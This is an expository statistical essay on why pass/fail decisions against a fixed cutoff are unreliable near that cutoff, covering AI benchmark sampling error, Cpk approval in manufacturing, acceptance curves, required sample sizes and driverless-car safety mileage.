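# Why pass/fail capability decisions are unreliable near the cutoff

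## True capability, measured capability and the cutoff

A pass/fail capability decision compares the result of a limited test with a fixed cutoff to determine whether something can proceed. Factories approve production processes this way, and AI developers use the same kind of rule to decide whether a system is good enough, or harmless enough, to release. Suppose an AI system solves exactly 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the requirement is at least 80%. A tester picks 100 of those tasks at random, and the system solves 77 and fails. The tester picks another 100 at random, and the unchanged system solves 83 and passes.

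Neither score is unusual. A system that truly solves 80% of the tasks will score 77 or lower on about 26% of such tests and 83 or higher on about 27% of them. But the random draw of tasks decides the result only when a system's true capability is near the cutoff. A system that solves 95% of the tasks would practically never score below 80 out of 100, and one that solves 60% would practically never reach 80.

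### What the test estimates

The *true capability* is the value that an unlimited, unbiased test would give, here 80%. Nobody observes it. The tester has only an *estimate*, computed from the tasks actually tried, which was 0.77 the first time and 0.83 the second. The *sampling error* is the difference between the estimate and the true capability that arises because the tester tried only some of the tasks, here minus 0.03 and then plus 0.03. The *cutoff* is the fixed value, chosen by whoever wrote the requirement, with which the tester compares the estimate. In this example it happens to equal the true capability, which is a property of the system and does not depend on that choice.

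The idea of a true capability assumes that the tested tasks represent some larger body of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this assumption explicit for language models by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. This is somewhat artificial, since most test sets are put together by hand. But without the assumption, a score of 83 describes only performance on those 100 tasks, and people who set requirements usually care about the tasks the system will meet later.

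*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two readings *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them, and it corresponds to true capability as defined above. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also cover the chance involved in which questions were included in the test. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

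### How large the sampling error is

Score each task 1 if the system solves it and 0 if it does not, and write p for the true capability. A single score then averages p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which works out to a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and its average over repeated tests:

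$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At p = 0.8 the numerator is 0.16, so the standard error is 0.4 divided by the square root of n. That gives 0.08 for 25 tasks, 0.04 for 100, 0.02 for 400 and 0.01 for 1,600. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. With 100 tasks, the scores of 77 and 83 are each three quarters of a standard error from the true value, so neither is unusual. A tester does not know p and uses the estimate instead, as Miller does. Using 0.77 or 0.83 still gives a standard error of about 0.04.

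The simple formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. However, some reading tests include several questions about one passage, and some multilingual tests repeat one question in many languages. A model that has trouble with a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so 100 such questions provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error about three times as large as the simple formula gives.

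Sampling error also has two sources. A score depends on which tasks the tester happened to pick and on how the system happened to perform on them, since a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of the score on a single question is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from the model's inconsistency.

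*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much AI programming agents' scores vary when the tasks stay the same. Each agent ran ten times on the same 500 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The tests covered three models, two sets of supporting software and two settings for the randomness of the models' output. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so with a cutoff of 24% it would have passed on some runs and failed on others. Setting the randomness to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

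That agent's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while the formula above gives 1.9 points for a success rate of 23.9% on 500 tasks. The two figures are compatible because the formula also includes the luck of which 500 tasks were drawn, which rerunning the same tasks does not measure. Anyone who treats the spread across reruns of a fixed benchmark as the whole uncertainty about true capability will therefore be overconfident.

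Many tests are far smaller than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, describes tests that typically run an agent 10 to 50 times on one task and compare the pass rate with a threshold. The true capability in such a test is the agent's success rate on that task. For a task that should succeed 90% of the time, the handbook sets the threshold at 80% to allow for sampling variation. With ten runs and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, so the 10-point margin is only slightly more than one standard error.

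### The same problem in a factory

Manufacturers were making decisions of this kind long before anyone tested language models, and their standard tool is a number called Cpk. It describes how comfortably the parts from a production process fit between the specification limits, the smallest and largest values that the customer will accept:

$$C_{pk} = \min\left(\frac{USL-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-LSL}{3\sigma}\right)$$

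USL and LSL are the upper and lower limits, μ is the process mean and σ is the standard deviation of individual parts. Cpk is the distance from the mean to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives an example with limits of 8 and 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean is 4 units from the upper limit and 8 from the lower. Dividing the smaller distance, 4, by three standard deviations, 6, gives a Cpk of 0.67. Moving the mean to the midpoint, 14, would raise Cpk to 1.0 without changing the spread.

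Customary cutoffs are 1.00, 1.33 and 1.67. A small increase in the index means far fewer bad parts. According to NIST, a centred process with normally distributed output makes 2,700 bad parts per million at 1.00, 64 at 1.33 and 0.6 at 1.66. *Understanding Process Capability Indices*, by Steiner, Abraham and MacKay, quotes the car industry's QS-9000 manuals of 1995, which by default required a Cpk of at least 1.33 from stable processes.

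Nobody knows μ and σ, so the engineer measures some parts and puts the sample mean and standard deviation into the formula. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, give 20 to 50 parts as the usual sample. Ellinger (2025), in *Capability Study Showdown*, describes 30 pieces as a common starting point but argues for 125. Most published advice recommends larger samples than are usual. Steiner and colleagues recommend at least 100 measurements. The toolmaker Hilti asks for 50 pieces in a short-term study and at least 125 in a long-term one. NIST reports that people generally consider about 50 values enough, but further down the same page it puts the need at 100 or more.

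NIST's approximation gives an estimated Cpk of 1.33 a standard error of about 0.18 with 30 parts and 0.09 with 125. The customary cutoffs are about 0.33 apart, so with 30 parts, the gap between 1.33 and 1.67 is less than two standard errors.

Two capability indices can disagree about the same parts for reasons unrelated to sample size. Steiner and colleagues computed Cpk and Ppk from 100 shaft diameters, measured in 25 groups of four. Cpk, with σ estimated from the variation within each group, was 1.71. Ppk, with σ estimated from all 100 values together, was 1.32. The same parts therefore scored above 1.67 on one index and below 1.33 on the other. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because the indices estimate different quantities, and the range-based Cpk leaves out the drift between groups. Steiner and colleagues recommend Ppk because the customer receives all the variation. As with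 benchmark and generalized accuracy, someone must decide which true value the cutoff refers to before asking how well a test estimates it.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Cpk index to AI products. It divides the distance between average performance and the limit by the distance between the average and the edge of its confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the true performance. That interval shrinks as the test grows, whereas the σ in the ordinary Cpk is a property of the parts and does not depend on how many are measured. For a system that scores 83% against a minimum of 80%, the adapted index would be about 0.4 after 100 tasks and 1.6 after 1,600. It therefore measures how sure the tester can be that the system clears the limit, not capability in the sense used here.

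### Minimum and maximum requirements

The requirements so far have all been minimums. Albertini and colleagues applied their method to two real requirements of this kind. A system that estimates free deck space on offshore platforms had to be acceptably accurate on at least 70% of test images, and a card-fraud detector had to catch at least 98% of actual frauds. A requirement can also be a maximum. In one of their illustrations, a fraud detector must have a false positive rate below 10%, meaning it flags fewer than one in ten legitimate transactions.

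For dangerous capabilities, the cutoff is a maximum. If the tasks are steps in a cyberattack, for example, a system must score below the cutoff to proceed. Real results do fall close to such cutoffs. Anthropic treated solving more than half of 45 hard programming problems as a sign of worrying autonomy, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.

In both cases, to *accept* means to let the process or system proceed. Only the side of the cutoff that leads to acceptance changes, and the same arithmetic applies. Counting failures instead of successes turns the maximum "solves at most 50% of the attack tasks" into the minimum "fails at least 50% of them". The standard error stays the same, because p(1 − p) has the same value for a success rate of 0.3 as for a failure rate of 0.7.

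A *false accept* passes a system whose true capability is on the wrong side of the cutoff, and a *false reject* fails a system whose true capability meets the requirement. With the 80% minimum, a system that truly solves 76% of tasks but scores 82 out of 100 is a false accept, and one that truly solves 84% but scores 78 is a false reject. The terms also apply when the cutoff is a maximum, as when a developer will release a model only if it solves fewer than 50% of a class of attack tasks. Releasing a model that truly solves 55% but scores 47 out of 100 is then a false accept, and withholding one that truly solves 45% but scores 52 is a false reject.

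These errors have other common names that are easy to mix up. Jiang and Yang call a false accept a Type I error and a false reject a Type II error. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, counts a pass as a false positive when the agent's true pass rate is below the threshold. In a test for dangerous capabilities, "positive" more naturally means that the tester found the danger, so a false positive is a false reject. "Accept" and "reject" stay the same with either meaning of "positive".

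By these definitions, the system in the opening example only just meets its requirement. Its score of 83 led to a correct decision and its score of 77 to a false reject. A system exactly at the cutoff passes only about half the time, so more testing of the same kind would keep producing both outcomes.

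## Why acceptance is about 50% at the cutoff

The system in the earlier example truly solves 80% of the tasks, exactly the minimum required to pass. It therefore passes when the test overestimates its capability and fails when the test underestimates it, however small the error. The two kinds of error are about equally common, so the system passes about half the time. A larger test makes the errors smaller, but overestimates remain about as common as underestimates, so the pass rate stays near 50%.

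### The acceptance curve

The *acceptance curve* gives the probability of acceptance for every possible true capability, for a given test and cutoff. Quality engineers call it the operating characteristic curve, or OC curve. Deriving it takes one approximation: over repeated tests, the estimate varies around the true capability in roughly the shape of a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the standard error is the spread of that curve. Write θ for the true capability, c for the cutoff and σ for the standard deviation of a single observation, which is 0.4 for one task at a success rate of 80%. The estimate is then

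$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,Z$$

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system passes when the estimate is at least c, which happens when Z is at least √n(c − θ)/σ. Because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\theta - c)}{\sigma}\right)$$

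where Φ(x) is the probability that Z falls below x. For the 80% requirement, with σ worked out separately for each success rate, the formula gives:

| True capability | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 78% | 31% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 82% | 70% | 85% | 98% |
| 84% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The number of tasks, n, enters the formula only through its square root, which multiplies the distance between the true capability and the cutoff. At the cutoff that distance is zero, so the chance of passing is Φ(0), or one half, for every n. Away from the cutoff, more tasks make the correct decision more likely, which narrows the range of doubtful cases. A system at 84% with 100 tasks and a system at 82% with 400 tasks have nearly the same chance of passing, because each is about one standard error above the cutoff.

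The ideal acceptance curve would be a step, with a 0% chance of acceptance below the requirement and a 100% chance above it. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspecting deliveries of parts, notes that a buyer can get this curve by inspecting every item in the delivery. An AI tester can't do the same when the requirement covers an unlimited body of tasks. If it covers only the fixed questions of a benchmark, the tester can run all of them, and the only randomness left is the model's inconsistency from run to run.

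Acceptance is exactly 50% when the cutoff equals the *median* of the possible estimates, the value that half of them exceed. A normal distribution's median equals its mean, so if an estimate is normally distributed and has no systematic error, its median is the true capability. Real estimates are only approximately normal, so acceptance is about 50% when the true capability is at the cutoff.

### The theorem for Cpk

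A success rate is an average of independent scores, and averages approach a normal distribution as n grows. Cpk is more awkward, because it is the smaller of two ratios, each with an estimated mean on top and an estimated standard deviation underneath. Jiang and Yang proved in March 2026 that approval based on Cpk nevertheless has the same acceptance curve in large samples:

$$P(\hat C_{pk} \ge C_0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,(C_{pk} - C_0)}{\sigma_C}\right) + o(1)$$

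Here C₀ is the cutoff, σ_C takes the place of σ, and o(1) is a remainder that goes to zero as n grows. When the true Cpk equals C₀, the probability of acceptance approaches one half as n grows.

The theorem assumes that the process mean is nearer to one specification limit than to the other, so small errors in the estimates don't change which limit determines Cpk. It also assumes that the errors in the sample mean and sample standard deviation, multiplied by √n, approach a joint normal distribution as n grows. This holds when the measurements are normally distributed, and for many other distributions. In an appendix, Jiang and Yang extend the result to an index for skewed measurements that uses percentiles in place of the mean and standard deviation.

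To find σ_C for normally distributed parts, suppose that the upper limit is the nearer one, so that Cpk is (USL − μ)/3σ. The sample mean has a variance of σ²/n around μ. If the sample mean is too high by a small amount e, the estimated Cpk falls by e/3σ, so errors in the mean contribute 1/9n to the variance of the estimate. The sample standard deviation has a variance of about σ²/2n around σ. If it is 1% too large, the estimated Cpk is about 1% too small, so these errors contribute Cpk²/2n. The two errors are independent for normal data, which means that their variances add up. Multiplying by n gives

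$$\sigma_C^2 = \frac{1}{9} + \frac{C_{pk}^2}{2}$$

The customary cutoff of 1.33 is 4/3 rounded, and at 4/3 the sum is 1/9 + 8/9 = 1. The standard error of an estimated Cpk near this cutoff is therefore one divided by the square root of the number of parts. Jiang and Yang print 1.05 for σ_C at 1.33, but their formula gives 0.998, so the printed value seems to be an arithmetic error. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from not knowing the spread of the parts, and the rest comes from not knowing their mean.

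With the sample sizes that factories use, acceptance at the cutoff is close to 50% but not exactly 50%. In *Making Decisions in Assessing Process Capability Index Cpk*, Pearn and Chen (1999) show that a Cpk estimate using a single specification limit exactly follows a non-central t distribution. For samples of 32 parts from a process with a true Cpk of 1.33 and a mean well away from the midpoint of the specification limits, this distribution implies that about 53% pass. More than half pass because the sample standard deviation is too small slightly more often than it is too large, which raises the estimated Cpk. Pearn and Chen multiply the estimate by a correction factor, about 0.976 for 32 parts, so that it is right on average. With the correction, only about 46% of samples pass. Acceptance would be 50% if the correction made the median of the estimates, rather than their mean, equal to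 the true Cpk.

### Scores that come in whole numbers

The number of solved tasks is a whole number, so a score can land exactly on the cutoff, and the rule must count such ties as passes or failures. With 25 tasks, a system that truly solves 80% gets exactly 20 right on about 20% of tests. It passes 62% of the time if the requirement is "at least 80%" (20 or more tasks), but only 42% of the time if the requirement is "more than 80%" (21 or more).

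Adding or dropping a single task can matter almost as much. On a 24-task test, the 80% cutoff is 19.2 tasks, so the system needs 20, or 83%. Its chance of passing is 46%, compared with 62% on the 25-task test.

Ties slowly become rarer as the test grows. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 80, the system passes 56% of the time. It passes 53% of the time with 400 tasks and a pass mark of 320, and just over 51% with 1,600 tasks. The excess over 50% shrinks at the same rate as the standard error.

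The 50% figure is least accurate for very high requirements on small tests, where the expected number of failures is too low for a bell curve to be a good approximation. The card-fraud detector mentioned earlier had to catch at least 98% of frauds. Suppose a detector's true catch rate is exactly 98%. On a test of 50 frauds, it may miss one, and it passes 74% of the time. On 49 frauds, one miss gives a score of 97.96%, so it must catch them all, and it passes 37% of the time. Describing either probability as about 50% would be misleading, so in cases like these the tester should use the exact binomial probabilities, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

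Some requirements happen to avoid this issue. Anthropic's cutoff for worrying autonomy was solving more than half of 45 problems. If the problems were an independent random draw, a model with a true success rate of 50% would stay below the cutoff exactly half the time, because its scores would be distributed symmetrically and no model can solve exactly half of an odd number of problems.

### A perfectly centred process

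Jiang and Yang's theorem excludes a process whose mean lies exactly midway between the specification limits. They warn that the limiting probability may not be one half in this case, but do not give its value. The following calculation, which is not theirs, derives it.

When the true mean is at the midpoint, every error in the sample mean counts against the process. Whether the sample mean comes out too high or too low, it is closer to one of the limits than the true mean is, and Cpk uses the closer limit. Only an error in the standard deviation can make the process look better than it is. Write C for the true Cpk. In large samples, the error of the estimate multiplied by √n behaves like

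$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{2}}\,W - \frac{1}{3}\,|Z|$$

where Z and W are independent standard normal numbers. Z comes from the error in the mean, and W is positive when the sample standard deviation is too small. A process exactly at the cutoff passes when this expression is at least zero, or in other words when |Z| is no larger than 3CW/√2.

Now treat Z and W as the coordinates of a random point on a plane. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The passing points form a wedge around the positive W axis, which extends by an angle of arctan(3C/√2) on each side. The probability of passing is the wedge's share of the full circle:

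$$P(\text{accept}) \to \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}}{3C}\right)$$

In this case, the probability of acceptance is 36% at a cutoff of 1.00, 39% at 1.33, and 41% at 1.67. More data will not bring these probabilities to 50%, because errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

For samples of ordinary size, *An effective decision making method for product acceptance* (Pearn and Wu, 2007) gives an exact formula for the probability of acceptance, which depends on the true Cpk, the number of parts and the distance of the mean from the midpoint. With 32 parts and both the true Cpk and the cutoff at 1.33, the probability is about 42% for a centred process and 53% for one that is well off-centre.

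Exact centring is uncommon, as Jiang and Yang argue, because processes drift, tools wear and specifications are often asymmetric. But the exception also affects processes that are only nearly centred, where the mean is so close to the midpoint that the sample mean could easily fall on the other side. Pearn and Wu found that the pass marks in their sampling plans stopped depending on centring once the mean was half a standard deviation from the midpoint for samples of 30 or more, or 0.35 standard deviations for samples of 100 or more. Engineers often aim for the midpoint, so many real processes could lie within that distance.

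The exception also affects Jiang and Yang's own evidence. They write that they simulated centred processes, which their theorem leaves out. By the calculation above, such processes should pass at the cutoff about 42% of the time with 32 parts, falling towards 39% as the samples grow. Instead, they report that acceptance at the cutoff approaches 50% and that the simulated curves fit the theorem better in larger samples. Perhaps the simulations behind that comparison used off-centre processes, since otherwise the reported agreement is hard to explain.

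In the follow-up paper, *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, Jiang and Yang (2026) again simulate a mean of zero with limits at equal distances on either side, which they describe as the regular case that the theory covers. One of their tables can be used to check the acceptance rate. It lists the average loss from accepting every process whose estimate reaches 1.33, when the loss from a false accept is between 2 and 100 times the loss from a false reject. Dividing each average loss by the corresponding ratio gives the share of samples accepted, which is between 39.6% and 40.7% in all six rows.

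The table's true Cpk of 1.33 cannot be quite right, because accepting such a process would be correct and cost nothing. The true value is probably 1.32, since the list of simulated values includes 1.32 but not 1.33. With that value and 32 parts, the exact formula gives an acceptance probability of 40% if the process is centred and 51% if it is well off-centre. The simulation therefore agrees closely with the calculation for centred processes, but not with the 50% that the paper quotes from the theorem.

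The practical effect is small. A centred process measured on 32 parts reaches 50% acceptance at a true Cpk of about 1.36 rather than 1.33, a difference much smaller than the standard error of 0.18. Jiang and Yang's general finding that decisions near the cutoff are unreliable still holds, but anyone who applies their simulated error rates to off-centre processes will expect too few false accepts and too many false rejects.

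### An older result

Jiang and Yang write in their first paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had formally described how reliable the plain cutoff rule is, or derived the limiting acceptance probability at the cutoff for capability indices. The general idea is much older. Acceptance sampling, the practice of judging a delivery by inspecting some of its items, has long relied on acceptance curves, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls the point where the curve crosses 50% the *indifference quality level*.

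The designers of sampling plans did not assume that the indifference point, where the chance of acceptance is 50%, should match the agreed quality. In one of the chapter's examples, a buyer inspects 51 items and accepts the delivery if at most 5 are defective. Deliveries at the agreed quality of 5% defective pass 96% of the time, and deliveries with 15% defective pass 20% of the time. The indifference point lies between the two, at about 11% defective. A rule that compares the raw estimate with the requirement puts the indifference point at the requirement, but a planner can choose a rule that puts it elsewhere.

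Some of these plans use measurements instead of counts and are very similar to a Cpk cutoff. In an example from *Variables Sampling Plans*, a chapter of the same textbook, a buyer measures 21 items, subtracts the lower specification limit from their mean, divides by the standard deviation and accepts the delivery if the result exceeds 1.967. Dividing by three turns this into a cutoff of 0.66 on a one-sided capability index. If the measurements are normal and the buyer already knows the standard deviation, the estimate is also normal. The formula for the acceptance curve is then exact, and a delivery at the cutoff passes exactly half the time. Pearn and Wu credit Lieberman and Resnikoff with extensive tables and acceptance curves for such plans, made for the 1950s US military standard MIL-STD-414.

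Earlier research on capability indices had also established most of this result. Kane's *Process Capability Indices* (1986), which Jiang and Yang cite, treated capability approval as a hypothesis test, for a simpler index that ignores centring. Chen and Pearn's *The asymptotic distribution of the estimated process capability index Cpk* (1997) derived normal limits for a closely related estimate of Cpk, using the same method as Jiang and Yang and without assuming that the parts are normally distributed. When the limit is a normal distribution centred on the true value, it follows directly that the probability of acceptance at the cutoff is one half. In 1999, Pearn and Chen called the usual comparison of the raw index with the requirement "highly unreliable" and plotted acceptance curves for a stricter rule.

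*Testing process performance based on capability index C-pk with critical values* (Pearn and Lin, 2004) expressed the exact distribution of the ordinary Cpk estimate as a mixture of two standard distributions and supplied programs for calculating pass marks. Pearn and Wu's 2007 formula covers the plain rule as the special case where the pass mark equals the requirement.

Jiang and Yang see a difference in kind between this work and theirs. A hypothesis test adjusts its pass mark to the sample size to keep the risk of error at a chosen level, while a contract fixes the cutoff in advance and lets the risk vary. The difference matters to the people who sign the contract, but the two rules are formally equivalent, as Jiang and Yang themselves say. Pearn and Chen tabulate pass marks that a process exactly at the requirement would reach by chance 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the time. Using the requirement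 itself as the pass mark amounts to choosing a rate of about 50%.

Jiang and Yang withdraw most of the claim in their follow-up paper, where they write that the behaviour at the cutoff follows from standard properties of the estimate and is "not introduced as a new theoretical phenomenon". This description is better. The March paper contributes a plain statement of the result for the rule that factories actually use, and measurements of how often real decisions fall near the cutoff. The 50% result is also more trustworthy because it is not new, since it does not depend on one recent paper whose simulations are open to doubt.

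## The uncertain zone and how it narrows with more test data

Few systems have a true capability exactly at the cutoff, but many are close to it, and decisions about them are almost as random as they would be at the cutoff. The *uncertain zone* is the range of true capabilities for which the chance of passing is between 5% and 95%.

### The width of the zone

The edges of the zone follow from the acceptance curve. At the upper edge, Φ(√n(θ − c)/σ) equals 0.95. The function Φ reaches 0.95 at 1.645, so the distance θ − c from the cutoff to the upper edge, written w, is

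$$w = \frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The curve is symmetric, so the lower edge lies the same distance below the cutoff. For the 80% requirement, σ is 0.4 and w is 0.658 divided by the square root of the number of tasks. So w is 13 percentage points for 25 tasks, 6.6 for 100, 3.3 for 400 and 1.6 for 1,600. Like the standard error, the zone's width halves only when the number of tasks quadruples, so the first halving in this series takes 75 extra tasks and the third takes 1,200.

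The limits of 5% and 95% are a convention. Limits of 10% and 90% reduce the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.282, which gives a half-width of 5.1 points on 100 tasks. Limits of 1% and 99% increase the multiplier to 2.326 and the half-width to 9.3 points. The zone is widest when the cutoff is 50%, because σ is largest there. With the 5% and 95% limits, its half-width is then 8.2 points on 100 tasks.

On small tests, the formula gets the zone's total width about right but puts the zone in the wrong place. It assumes σ is the same throughout the zone, but scores vary more for a system at 65% than for one at 90%. For 25 tasks, the formula gives a zone from 67% to 93%, while exact binomial probabilities give 62% to 89%. A ten-run test with a pass mark of eight, like those some developers run on AI agents, has an uncertain zone from 49% to 91%, so an agent that fails half the time would pass it slightly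 more than 5% of the time.

### Errors on smaller tests

For a system just below the cutoff, the chance of a false accept rises quickly as the test gets smaller. The table gives normal approximations of this chance for two systems that should fail the 80% requirement.

| Tasks | Half-width of the zone | Chance that a 78% system passes | Chance that a 60% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.6 points | 3% | practically 0 |
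| 400 | 3.3 points | 17% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 6.6 points | 31% | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 13 points | 40% | 2% |

The exact figure for the 78% system on 25 tasks is even worse. The system passes 52% of the time if a score equal to the cutoff counts as a pass.

By contrast, the 60% system's exact chance of passing on 25 tasks is only 3%, so even this small test rejects it reliably. Whether 25 tasks are enough therefore depends on which systems the test has to tell apart.

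### Why more data help everywhere except at the cutoff

The uncertain zone shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows, but a system exactly at the cutoff still passes about half the time, however large the test is.

A system that truly solves 79.9% of tasks is inside the uncertain zone of every ordinary test, but a test of about 430,000 tasks would put it outside. Any other capability that differs from the 80% cutoff would also fall outside with enough tasks, though the number needed varies. A capability of exactly 80% stays inside the zone at every test size. However many tasks a test has, some other capabilities are also close enough to the cutoff to fall inside.

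The uncertain region's width is proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the 50% chance at the cutoff itself remains. Jiang and Yang blur this distinction. They write that fixed thresholds create a "non-vanishing decision uncertainty region" that a larger sample cannot eliminate, even though they give the same 1/√n width and prove in a proposition in the next paragraph that the region contracts.

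They allow an exception when the true capability "departs from the threshold at a faster rate". This is confusing because a real process's capability does not change when an engineer measures more parts. The phrase comes from their theorem, which considers a series of imaginary processes that get closer to the cutoff as the sample grows, so that each stays the same number of standard errors away. A real process stays at a fixed distance from the cutoff, and the number of standard errors in that distance grows without limit as the sample grows. The exception therefore covers every process that is not exactly at the cutoff. In the follow-up paper, which is clearer, Jiang and Yang confine the uncertainty to a neighbourhood of the cutoff whose size is of the order of 1/√n.

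According to the first paper's conclusion, the risk of a wrong decision also falls at the rate 1/√n. That rate is correct for the width of the zone and for the share of wrong decisions across a broad spread of processes, but the risk for any single process away from the cutoff eventually falls much faster. Going from 400 to 1,600 tasks halves the width of the zone but cuts the 78% system's chance of passing from 17% to 3%.

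### The zone for Cpk

Jiang and Yang used simulation to estimate how often pass/fail decisions based on Cpk are wrong. For each combination of true Cpk and sample size, they generated many samples of normally distributed measurements, computed Cpk from each, compared it with the 1.33 cutoff and counted the wrong decisions. The errors are concentrated in a zone around the cutoff, which narrows as the sample size grows. With 32 parts, the error rate is above 30% whenever the true Cpk is within 0.05 of the cutoff. A second simulation, with skewed measurements and the percentile-based index, produced a similar zone with a somewhat different shape.

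The 30% figure is low for most real processes. The normal approximation gives an error rate of 39% at a distance of 0.05 from the cutoff. The exact distribution gives 42% for an off-centre process with a true Cpk of 1.28, and 31% for a centred one, the kind that Jiang and Yang describe simulating. Above the cutoff, a centred process with a true Cpk of 1.38 fails about 46% of the time.

Since σ_C is about 1 near this cutoff, the half-width of the zone for 32 parts is 1.645/√32, or 0.29. The zone runs from 1.04 to 1.62, which is nearly the whole range between the customary cutoffs of 1.00 and 1.67. Testing 125 parts would cut the half-width to 0.15.

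### How many tasks a decision needs

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of tasks at which a system at distance d from the cutoff reaches the edge of the zone, and so gets the right decision 95% of the time:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

For the 80% cutoff, this is about 43 tasks at 10 percentage points away, 173 at 5 points, 1,080 at 2 and 4,330 at 1. A process whose Cpk is 0.05 from a cutoff of 1.33 also needs about 1,080 measured parts, more than thirty times the 32 in the simulation.

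The formula depends on the distance to the cutoff, which nobody knows before the test. A tester can instead set d to the smallest shortfall that would matter in use. If a system at 78% would do almost as much harm or good as one at 80%, there is little reason to run 1,080 tasks to tell them apart. If the requirement is strict, the tester has to run them or accept frequent errors.

All these numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. On the reading test where Miller found a standard error three times the simple one, the zone would be three times as wide, and the tester would need about nine times as many questions to bring it back to the same width.

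### Test miles for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safer than human drivers. Their cutoff was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the cars' rate had to be below it. Because deaths are so rare, showing this would take an enormous number of miles.

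They started with the most favourable case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

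Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one. The number of deaths over a given distance varies with a variance equal to its average, so σ for one mile is the square root of the death rate λ. With λ₀ for the human rate, the sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_0-\lambda}\right)^2$$

and gives about 5 billion miles. If the rule were simply that the observed death rate must be below the human rate, this fleet would pass 95% of the time after that distance. Kalra and Paddock used a stricter rule, under which the difference also had to be statistically significant. After 5 billion miles, the fleet's true death rate is exactly at this stricter pass mark, so the fleet passes only half the time. It takes 11 billion miles to raise its chance to 80%.

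The requirement rises from 11 billion to 215 billion miles when the improvement is 5% instead of 20%. Most of the increase arises because the distance to the cutoff is a quarter as large, which requires 16 times as many miles. The rest comes from the higher death rate, which makes the count of deaths more variable. Kalra and Paddock note that the miles needed approach infinity as the difference approaches zero.

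When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about 200 times as far, but only 2% of the 11 billion miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

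For injuries, the number of miles needed depends on the size of the improvement. In 2016 Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That was reasonable for a modest improvement, but the improvement turned out to be large. Waymo counts 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. With these two rates, about 2 million miles would give an 80% chance of a significant result. A 20% reduction from the same human rate would need about 33 million. *Driving to Safety* had already found that tests of injury rates become practical once the cars are at least 25% better than people.

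The size of the difference matters in independent data too. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. In Austin alone, it found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, from a relatively small sample. That difference is too small, over too few miles, to show whether the cars there were better or worse than people.

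### Stopping a test early

A tester who fixes the number of tasks in advance runs as many on a system far below the cutoff as on a borderline one. Stopping early can avoid some of this waste. *Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) gives the example of an inspector who rejects a batch if a sample contains too many defective items, and who can stop as soon as the count reaches the limit. Likewise, a tester with 100 tasks and a pass mark of 80 can stop at the 21st failure, because the system can no longer pass. A system that solves 60% of tasks reaches its 21st failure after roughly 50 tasks, and the decision is always the same as on the full test.

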